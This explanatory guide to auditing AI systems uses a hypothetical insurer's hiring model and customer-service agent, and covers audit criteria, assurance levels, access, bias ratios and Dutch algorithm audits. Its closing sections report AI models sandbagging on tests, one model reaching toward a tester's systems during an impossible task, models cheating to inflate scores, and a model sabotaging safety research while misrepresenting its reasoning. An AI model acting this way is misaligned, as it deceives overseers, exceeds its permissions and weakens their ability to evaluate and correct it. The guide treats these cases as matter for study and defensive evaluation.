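Auditors need criteria, meaning the requirements against which they judge what they find. There are four main sources:

| Source | Example for the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law | New York City's rules on hiring tools, if they cover the CV model | May not address the harm in question |
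| Published standard | Industry guidelines for applications built on AI models | Has to suit many firms, so may overlook what is peculiar to one |
| The organisation's own policy | A recruiter must read every application below the cut-off | The firm can write a policy that is easy to follow |
| A specific claim | The agent passes unanswerable questions to staff | Leaves out everything the firm did not claim |

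*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, provides audit criteria for organisations that buy AI services, such as the insurer with its automatic meeting summaries. The companion document, *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, suits the customer-service agent better because the insurer built that application itself. The AP criteria include checking that a firm fixes the most serious findings first and verifies each repair once it is in use.

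Auditors can go into more depth when they assess a specific claim. METR (2026) reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report, on the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research. METR could examine that section's argument closely, but its verdict did not cover the rest of the report.

#### Passing a weak test

An unsafe system can pass an audit if the criteria are weak enough. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before releasing a system. Auditors could confirm the claim from the minutes of one meeting.

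A policy with numbers can be just as weak. Suppose the insurer's policy requires the agent to refer to staff at least 95% of questions that match no clause. In the November test, it referred 291 of 300, or 97%, so it complied. But the policy sets no limit on wrong answers to questions that match a clause in an old wording. Even if the agent got half of those wrong, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

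To avoid this, auditors ask both whether each control would manage the risk if everyone followed it (design effectiveness) and whether people and software follow it in practice (operating effectiveness). The agent's control operates well but has a design gap, which the auditors should report even though the agent complies with the policy.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess frontier developers against laws and good industry practice as well as the companies' own claims, and to choose their own measures. Auditors who do so should agree on the main criteria with the organisation they are auditing before they start. If they add a requirement after seeing the results, managers can fairly object that nobody told them about it.

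### The level of assurance

The insurer can choose between limited and reasonable assurance for its own systems. The board relies on recruiters reading rejected applications, so it should pay for reasonable assurance that they do. A brief review giving limited assurance may be enough for meeting summaries.

Brundage and colleagues divide assurance for frontier developers more finely, into AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, and the two levels above it go further. Their estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

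| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| What auditors take on trust | Most of what the company tells them | That the areas they sample are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very little, beyond well-studied cryptography |
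| What they can catch | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in safeguards | Carelessness and selective use of test results | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |
| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| When feasible | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

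The first two levels differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but otherwise rely heavily on formal statements by the company. After three weeks, they might conclude that they had found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. They could then say whether the company followed its own release procedure.

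The higher levels depend on techniques that researchers are still developing. One is compute accounting, which tracks a company's use of computing power to find out whether it has trained a model without telling the auditors. AAL-4 would add unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

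They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which they suggest could be defined as those that have produced, in the past year, a system within three months of the best at the time.

By December 2026, outside evaluators were working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but working on site does not by itself make an assessment AAL-2. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests of whether its models behave as intended. An AAL-2 assessment would take months and cover more of the company's practices.

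A high assurance level means only that the auditors are confident in their conclusion, which could be that a company's safeguards are poor. An insurer whose supplier advertises an AAL-2 audit still has to read the findings and check which models they cover.

### Access

Auditors' access to a system limits what they can conclude about it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only question a system and study its answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of its workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access gives them full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about the system's development and use.

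Auditors should list the items they need in the contract, because the labels vary. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, for example, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves them out. Each item supports different claims:

| Access | A claim it could support | A claim it could not support |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | The agent passed 291 of 300 unanswerable questions to staff | The agent has no worse faults than those the testers found |
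| Weights and other internals | The CV model's score depends on gaps in employment | Recruiters correct unfair scores |
| Training data | The firm seldom hired people with employment gaps | The finished model marks such people down |
| Logs | New York recruiters opened 31 of 100 rejected applications | They read those 31 with care |
| Policies, minutes and test reports | The firm requires a recruiter to read each application | Recruiters do so |
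| Interviews and observation | Recruiters confirm rejections in batches because they are short of time | Every office does the same |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. An AI system is also easier to test this way than a human process. To test ordinary hiring for discrimination, auditors would have to assemble everyone involved and watch them judge a set of applications, whereas they can query a model as often as they like. The results match how the system behaves in practice only if auditors query the same version, with the same settings, that customers use, and if the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test, so the paper goes too far in saying that a match is guaranteed.

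Outside auditors have still achieved a good deal with little access. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reports that black-box audits have helped reduce harm, particularly when auditors also studied how people used the system. Auditors of pymetrics's candidate-screening software had grey-box access.

An auditor who sees only documents can still reach a useful but narrower conclusion. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether somebody could retrain one of its downloadable models to be dangerous. METR could judge whether the method was sound without the model's weights, but it could not confirm the results that way. For another review, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

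The insurer can give its auditors everything about the CV model. For the customer-service agent, it can provide the instructions, documents, permissions and conversation logs, but it has only black-box access to the language model. The auditors can reach a firm conclusion about how the agent handles customers' questions, but they should not give an opinion on how the supplier trained the model.

Access is also useless if the evidence does not exist. Verma and colleagues list poor documentation and inadequate logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI. If the recruitment software had not recorded when somebody opened an application, the auditors could not have used the logs to discover the problem in New York. Auditors should check what a system records before they agree to audit it.

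#### Clean rooms and other safeguards

Companies have good reasons to restrict access. Model weights are valuable to thieves, and the insurer's claim files contain medical reports. Auditors can examine such material in a clean room, an isolated environment where they can inspect it but not remove it. In Gomez and colleagues' version, the auditors' computers connect to a separate network, with copying, screen capture and external drives disabled. For the most sensitive items, the auditors must come to the company's premises.

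A company can also restrict access by role, so that general auditors see policies and meeting minutes while a few technical specialists see the weights. Or it can limit how long auditors have and how many queries they can run, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

However, security can conflict with independence. Gomez and colleagues want the clean room to log everything the evaluators do, while Brundage and colleagues want it to stop the company from seeing the tests, because the company could otherwise train its models to pass them. A third party could keep the logs and open them only if it suspected a leak.

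#### Permission to look and permission to publish

Auditors may have access to evidence they cannot publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

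The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had secured the right to say whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, although they can't check the redacted evidence.

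The scope can also shrink during negotiations. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, including Apollo and METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Apollo had done so by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that the narrower access might leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

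Agreed definitions would make disputes over access easier to settle. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access, but it relies on public information, so these levels may not match what companies now provide. Auditors should agree in advance what they will do if the auditee refuses them access. Gomez and colleagues say that internal auditors without the necessary technical access should give only limited assurance and explain why. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying that outside auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

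### Frequency and expiry

An organisation has to decide how often to revise its audit plan and how often to repeat each audit. Revising the plan takes much less work than repeating an audit, since it mainly takes up the time of the head of internal audit. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends reviewing the plan every quarter.

Gomez and colleagues show how quickly a plan can become outdated. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyber attacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. A plan the board approved in August might have put too little effort into that risk.

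By convention, auditors review high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every one to two years and low-risk ones every two to three. Gomez and colleagues think yearly audits suit governance and stable systems, but conclusions about frontier models may be out of date within months. After a serious incident, auditors can return every quarter until they are satisfied that the fixes have lasted. For an unexpected problem, they can do a quick review in six to eight weeks, although it gives only limited assurance. More frequent audits take engineers and safety staff away from their work.

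Continuous auditing, in which software checks controls automatically, reduces that burden. The insurer's software could report daily how many rejections a recruiter confirmed within ten seconds of opening the application. Somebody would still have to audit the software, because a fault in it could produce falsely reassuring reports for months.

Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to name the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or go back for review when they change materially. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change has to be. The insurer can decide in advance for its own systems, and it need not discard a whole audit each time:

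| Change | Conclusion that lapses | Conclusion that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the language model | How often the agent misstates cover | Who must approve changes to the agent |
| The agent gains the power to pay small claims | Whether its permissions are safe | Whether the document store holds current wordings |
| Data scientists retrain the CV model | Whether its scores penalise employment gaps | Whether recruiters open rejected applications |
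| The recruitment software changes | Whether it blocks unread rejections | How the CV model scores applicants |

A company that runs its own model can detect changes by comparing the cryptographic fingerprint of the version it tested with that of the version in use. The insurer can't do this with the language model because it doesn't have the model's files. It could instead ask the agent the same 200 questions every week and investigate any noticeable change in the answers. This would not catch every update, so the audit report should also carry an expiry date.

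## Auditing a model that makes decisions about people

The insurer's audit plan for 2027 gives the auditors 25 working days to find out whether the CV model's high scorers make better employees than its low scorers, and whether the scores put some groups of applicants at a disadvantage. Banks have checked scoring models for much longer than most employers have, so SR 26-2, the American regulators' guidance for banks, is a good place to start. Its text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

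The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates, and excludes simple spreadsheet sums and fixed rules. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They define model risk by its financial consequences, so an auditor who applies the guidance to a hiring model has to assess harm to applicants as well.

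The guidance excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that replaced the CV model and marked each application out of 100, even if every score stayed the same. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators, announced that the regulators would ask for information on how banks use such AI. In the meantime, banks have to choose their own controls for it. An auditor could still monitor a language model's scores and compare them with outcomes, but would learn much less about its design.

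### Design and training data

To assess conceptual soundness, auditors examine the choices that went into a model, beginning with what it predicts. The CV model learned from past hiring decisions, so it could match them 95% of the time and still be useless for finding good claims handlers.

The auditors then trace the training data to its source. They might draw 50 training records, find the original applications and check several things:

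- **Coverage.** If nearly all the records come from London, the New York scores depend on an untested assumption that the two job markets are alike.
- **Labels.** An applicant who turned down an offer may appear in the data as a rejection.
- **Definitions.** The training data might count only gaps of more than six months, while the live software also counts three months of parental leave.
- **Permission.** The firm may have collected the applications for a purpose that did not include training a model.

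When theory gives little help in judging a model's design, SR 26-2 suggests comparing the model with others. The insurer could compare its model with a simple rule, such as requiring the right qualification and two years' experience. If recruiters found equally good candidates with the rule, the insurer would have little reason to accept the model's risks.

Good documentation makes the audit quicker. Auditors can test the documentation by giving it to a data scientist who did not build the model and asking them to reproduce the scores of 20 applications. If the data scientist cannot do so, the insurer would struggle to repair the model after its builders had left.

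### Comparing scores with job performance

A lender can do outcomes analysis fairly well for the loans it makes, because it can see whether borrowers repay. The insurer has no record of job performance for the job applicants it rejects, and it mostly hires high scorers.

Suppose a firm uses a model to score job applicants. It has hired 60 people with scores between 80 and 95, and their scores bear no relation to their managers' ratings a year later. The model may be worthless, or it may still be good at separating an applicant who deserves 85 from one who deserves 30. Nobody can check this if the firm never hires applicants with low scores.

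One solution is to interview some low scorers. Each year the insurer could invite 50 randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off and 50 from above it, and hide the scores from the interviewers. If 15 of the high scorers and 14 of the low scorers did well, the cut-off would be doing almost nothing to identify applicants who interview well. But interviews only predict job performance, and managers' ratings can repeat the prejudices of the old hiring decisions. The auditors should also look for other measures, such as how often a claims handler's decisions have to be corrected.

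In most cases, SR 26-2 expects banks to validate a model before they first use it. If a bank needs the model sooner, the guidance recommends telling those affected about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An employer could run a new model for three months without showing recruiters its output, then compare its results with theirs.

### Monitoring the model and the people who use it

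A model that worked last year may not suit this year's applicants. For the CV model, the insurer could track the share of applicants above the cut-off each month, by role and office, and investigate any change of more than five percentage points. SR 26-2 lists three responses to a model that no longer performs as expected: an overlay (a correction applied to its output), an adjustment to the model, or a rebuild.

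The guidance also warns that a sound model can carry high risk if people misuse it. If the insurer's managers started deciding promotions by CV score, they would be using the model for a purpose nobody had tested. The data scientists may not know about such a use, so the auditors can check for it by asking who receives the scores.

Measuring how much the score influences recruiters is harder. If recruiters agree with the model nine times in ten, they may be deferring to it, or their judgments and the model's score may reflect the same facts in the application. The insurer could hide the score from recruiters for a random sample of applications. If recruiters reject far fewer people when they can't see the score, it is influencing decisions more than the firm's policy suggests.

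#### Models whose code the supplier withholds

A supplier may refuse to disclose its code, data or method. SR 26-2 acknowledges this but still expects the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance, and to monitor its results. If the bank customises the product, it should document and justify the changes. An employer that sets its own cut-off score for a bought-in hiring tool has made this kind of change, which the supplier's tests may not cover.

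Auditors who cannot see the code can still submit matched applications that differ only in an employment gap, and compare the tool's past scores with outcomes. They should also ask the supplier which people it tested the tool on. A validation study of American sales staff would be weak evidence about claims handlers in London. If the supplier's answers are too vague to support any conclusion, the auditors should report that, and the employer can restrict the tool's use or buy a different one.

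### New York City's bias audit

SR 26-2 contains no test for discrimination, but New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires one for hiring. Employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) sets out which tools the law covers and what the auditor must calculate.

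A tool counts under the law if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions. In New York, the insurer's recruiters had confirmed 69 of 100 sampled rejections without opening the application, so the score was probably the only factor in those cases, though the insurer might argue that its recruiters make the decisions. The software now requires recruiters to open each application, so whether the tool still counts depends on how much weight they give the score. The insurer would be wise to assume that the law applies.

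The employer's internal auditors cannot do the audit, because the rule disqualifies anyone who works for the employer or the tool's supplier. It also disqualifies anyone who helped to build, distribute or use the tool, or who has a significant financial interest in either company.

The auditor first calculates the selection rate, the share of applicants in each category who move forward, then divides it by the rate of the most selected category to get the impact ratio. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must then publish the figures on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

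The rule sets no minimum ratio. Under federal guidelines, agencies have generally treated a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, and many employers use that figure informally. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance does not require employers to act on the result. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the state comptroller has found enforcement "ineffective".

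#### A ratio of 0.73

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply to the New York office in a year, and 120 of the men and 44 of the women move forward. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73. If four more women had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.80.

Chance might explain the gap. To find out, the auditors can use a *z*-test, which compares the gap with the variation they would expect if men and women had the same underlying chance of success. Across both groups, 164 of 600 applicants moved forward, or 27.3%, which gives:

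*z* = (0.30 − 0.22) ÷ √[0.273 × 0.727 × (1/400 + 1/200)] = 0.08 ÷ 0.0386 ≈ 2.1

By convention, statisticians take a *z* above about 2 as a sign that chance is an unlikely explanation. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With a quarter as many applicants and the same rates, the result looks quite different:

| | Men who moved forward | Women who moved forward | Impact ratio | *z* | Plausible range for the ratio (95% confidence) |
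|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 120 of 400 | 44 of 200 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| Quarter of the sample | 30 of 100 | 11 of 50 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.40 to 1.34 |

In the smaller sample, chance would produce such a gap about 30% of the time. An auditor who reported only "no significant difference" would mislead the board, because the women's true rate could still be less than half the men's. At a very large employer, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If 30% of 40,000 men and 28.5% of 20,000 women moved forward, the ratio would be 0.95 but *z* would be 3.8. Auditors should report the ratio and its range together, although the city requires only the ratio.

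Small categories make the ratios unstable. In one of DCWP's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish its numbers and rate.

This exception doesn't help much in a small firm. Another of the city's examples has 168 applicants, including four men who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of the four score above the median, so their group ties for the highest rate, and the auditor compares every other group with that rate. The auditor can't exclude the group because four people are 2.4% of the total, and only groups below 2% can be excluded.

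#### Scores above the median

For a tool that scores applicants, the rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of each category scoring above the median of the whole sample. This measure can miss a large difference at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 40 scorers, 30 men and 10 women, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

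The insurer's auditor should therefore calculate both rates. The CV model produces scores, but applicants experience the cut-off.

#### What pooling hides

Combining different jobs can conceal a problem completely. Suppose the insurer is filling two roles:

| | Men who moved forward | Women who moved forward | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role X | 100 of 200 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
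| Role Y | 20 of 200 (10%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 2.50 |
| Both roles | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.00 |

Men and women do equally well in the combined figures, but women do much worse than men in role X, and men do much worse than women in role Y, with an impact ratio of 0.40 under the city's method. Other women's success in role Y doesn't help a woman rejected for role X. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, since *z* is about 2.5 in role X and 3.4 in role Y.

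Pooling results across roles can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any role. Suppose an organisation accepts half of the applicants for one role and a tenth for another, with equal rates for men and women in each. If 300 of 400 men and 50 of 200 women apply for the first role, and the rest apply for the second, the organisation accepts 40% of the men and 20% of the women overall. The ratio of the women's acceptance rate to the men's is 1.00 in each role but 0.50 in the pooled data.

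The city's rule doesn't require a breakdown by role, and it allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The recruitment agency that shortlists candidates for the insurer could therefore publish a good ratio based mostly on other firms' vacancies, so the insurer should ask for the results for its own roles.

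Missing data can also distort the ratio. In one of the city's examples, the calculation includes about 2,570 people and excludes 250 whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. The published summary must give the number excluded, but readers can't tell how the tool treated them.

#### Changes in federal policy

The federal government is turning against this kind of comparison. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, had adopted an unconstitutional reading of the law on disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group. The office also criticised the federal guidelines on which the city's calculations are modelled. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules in those guidelines,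 with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027.

In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop requiring the workforce reports that the city uses for its race and sex categories. None of this repeals the city's law, but the city may have to write its own categories.

### Two Dutch audits of government models

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined algorithms from different fields and of varying complexity against one set of basic requirements. The court had drawn up these requirements with public bodies the year before because the government had no such set. It chose algorithms in current use, looking for those with a large effect on the public and a high risk of irresponsible use.

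The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine algorithms met every requirement. Those three were used to judge medical fitness to drive, match traffic fines to vehicles and check benefit payments. The police had not checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its bought-in software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Six of the organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

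The court deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so the failure rate it found is a poor guide to government systems in general. It also found that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined fewer models in more depth when it audited the probation service. Probation staff used OXREC, a statistical model developed at Oxford University, about 43,500 times a year to estimate whether a suspect or offender would commit another crime. The estimate appears in the service's advice to prosecutors and judges. For its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the inspectorate read the source code and training materials, interviewed staff, and ran the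 calculation for all 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs.

| What the inspectors examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Software | Since 2018, it had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and used a wrong value for drug problems |
| Training data | The developers used data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the service also applied the model to Dutch suspects who had not been convicted |
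| Definitions | Eleven of the 13 inputs differed from the originals; for example, the service counted voluntary work as a job |
| Missing input | The software assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness, so it understated the risk for people who did |
| Outcomes | In a Dutch validation, the model's AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden |
| Monitoring | Nobody had repeated the validation since the launch |
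| Human use | Staff reached the same risk category as the model in 78% of cases |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The Dutch validation also found that OXREC greatly overestimated reoffending in the Netherlands, so the developer lowered everyone's estimate. That corrected the average without changing how the model weighed each person's characteristics.

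The service had commissioned this validation before launch, but the study could not have revealed the swapped formulas, because they were in the service's own software. The insurer can check for the same kind of fault by putting 20 applications through both its live software and the data scientists' original model. Any difference in the scores needs an explanation.

In the simulation, the faults changed the risk category for general reoffending in 21% of input combinations, usually making it too low. The simulation weighted every combination equally, however rare among real offenders. It also compared the faulty calculation with the intended one, so it did not measure how often either correctly predicted a crime. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) therefore misstated the result when it reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time".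 The inspectors did not examine how far the errors had affected actual advice or sentences.

The 78% agreement is hard to interpret too, as the inspectors acknowledge, because nobody knows what staff would have decided without the model. The model may have influenced them, because the software displayed OXREC's result immediately before asking for their own judgement, and a training podcast compared their judgement without the model to a coin toss.

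The service had also failed to act on a warning. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OXREC's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that the score moved the estimates by only 0–2% on average. If so, the service could have removed the score with little effect on its estimates, but the inspectors found that it had neither tested the model without the score nor measured discrimination.

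According to DutchNews.nl, the service has now stopped using the system. The government's Algorithm Register records that researchers are repeating the Dutch validation.

### What a passed bias test leaves unexamined

The probation inspectors found most of the faults by reading code and tracing data. An auditor who calculated only the ratios New York City requires would do neither. The ratios also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could publish good results for a tool that rejects nearly everyone who is over 50 or has a disability.

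They could also miss the risk in the insurer's own register. Suppose 60 of 200 women move forward, the same rate as for men. If only two of the 40 women with an employment gap move forward, their selection rate is 5%, compared with 36% for the other women. The impact ratio for women is still 1.00. To find this problem, the auditors have to compare applicants with and without gaps, or use matched applications.

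A model can also select two groups at the same rate but make more mistakes about one of them. Suppose 160 of 400 male applicants and 80 of 200 female applicants could do the job well. The model selects 120 men, including 110 of the capable ones, and 60 women, including only 20 of the capable ones. Both selection rates are 30%, but the model selects 69% of the capable men and only 25% of the capable women. The insurer could estimate such figures only by learning more about the people it rejects, for instance by interviewing a random sample of them.

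A good ratio also does not show that a tool predicts job performance. If the CV model gave every applicant a random score, men and women would have almost equal selection rates in a large sample, so the insurer could publish an excellent bias audit even though the model was useless. A low ratio does not prove that a tool is unlawful, because a genuine requirement, such as a professional licence, may exclude more people from one group than another.

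In that situation, the employer needs evidence that the requirement matters for the job. An amendment to New York State's human rights law requires an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is consistent with business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need, according to JD Supra. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reports that experts advise employers to keep testing for adverse impact and validating their selection methods despite the change in federal policy. The insurer would benefit from studying which new recruits become good claims handlers even if no law required it, because it uses its CV model to find them.

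## Auditing general-purpose models and the safeguards around them

The CV model does one job, so auditors can compare its scores with how well the people it selected went on to perform. They can't check the language model behind the insurer's customer-service agent this way, because it has many uses. Other customers may use the same model to write software or mark essays, and nobody could list the right answer to every request. Auditors also have no past cases of the worst harms to count.

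Auditors test general-purpose models for specific risks. Capability tests measure whether a model could help somebody do serious damage. Behaviour tests check for harmful or deceptive actions that nobody asked for. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get round protections such as refusals and filters. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. For example, it may be capable of giving dangerous help with chemistry but still refuse nearly every dangerous request.

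### One evaluation, from threat to conclusion

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluation might go like this:

1. **Threat.** Biologists describe who might try this and what usually stops them. They decide that novices mostly fail because they can't work out why an experiment has gone wrong.
2. **Task.** The developer writes 200 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, using harmless organisms.
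3. **Scoring.** Specialists agree on a marking scheme and give the questions to trained biologists, who get 60% right on average.
4. **Threshold.** Before testing the model, the developer decides that a score of 60% will trigger stronger safeguards.
5. **Result.** The model answers 108 questions correctly, or 54%.
6. **Conclusion.** The model scored below the threshold, but with only 200 questions its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 61%. The developer can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

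The cautious response is to add the stronger safeguards anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025, when pre-release tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

Each step can fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends checking whether questions of this kind test the real obstacle or only general knowledge of microbiology. Hacking exercises have a similar problem, because a model that is good at puzzles may still be poor at attacking a real network.

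### Checking the developer's own tests

Auditors seldom have time to repeat everything, so they concentrate on surprising results and those close to a threshold, such as the 54%. They then look for reasons the developer's figure might be wrong.

A model can score below its real ability because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it no tools or counted refusals as wrong answers. Its score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a task one time in five, and its attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. A developer that reports only the first try may greatly understate what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve.

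A model might also hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform on certain tests. Further training on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored their full performance. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so auditors can more safely use this method to measure ability than to conclude that a model was hiding it.

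Next, auditors check that the developer tested the version it released. Outside testers often work on an early version. For example, Apollo Research received two early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 two days apart in January 2026, according to the model's system card (the developer's published account of its tests), quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. If training continues after the tests, auditors need to know what changed and which tests the developer repeated.

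Missing results are harder to spot. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. An auditor can ask for a log of every test run and compare it with the published report. In the biology example, the auditor might find a second logged run in which the model could search the web and scored 63%. If the developer published only the 54% result, its report would be accurate but badly misleading.

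Transluce has agreed to review transcripts of earlier test runs during its pilot at OpenAI, and will state publicly which of its requests for access OpenAI declined. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A bad result on one of these models would reach the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not OpenAI's customers.

Auditors also have to read transcripts, because a score doesn't show how a model got it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, once gave a model a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The score alone would have shown only a failed task. Cheating can also inflate a score, and the institute treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum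 because its detection software may miss some.

Finally, auditors check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic judged the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". A judgement like that has to rest on more than one test. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it considered capability tests, an audit of the model's behaviour, the record of models already in use and the safeguards around them. It also read internal documents and interviewed key employees. An auditor who disagrees with such a conclusion should be able to identify which evidence doesn't support it.

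### Testing how a model behaves

Developers increasingly use AI models to help build the next ones, so a model that secretly sabotaged safety research could do lasting damage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for such sabotage by giving them simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company. In later tests by UK AISI, Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and its outputs were more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

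Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so testers now automate much of the work. Anthropic staff think of situations where an agent's failure would do harm, write them up as simulated workplaces, and use Petri, an open-source testing tool, to run models through them. People then review the results.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the testing of a new AI model, describes 320 automated audits of each model, with 20 runs of each of 16 scenarios. A second AI model graded how far the audited model went in weakening human control over itself. The testers discarded runs in which the audited model seemed to recognise a test or never reached the point where it had to decide.

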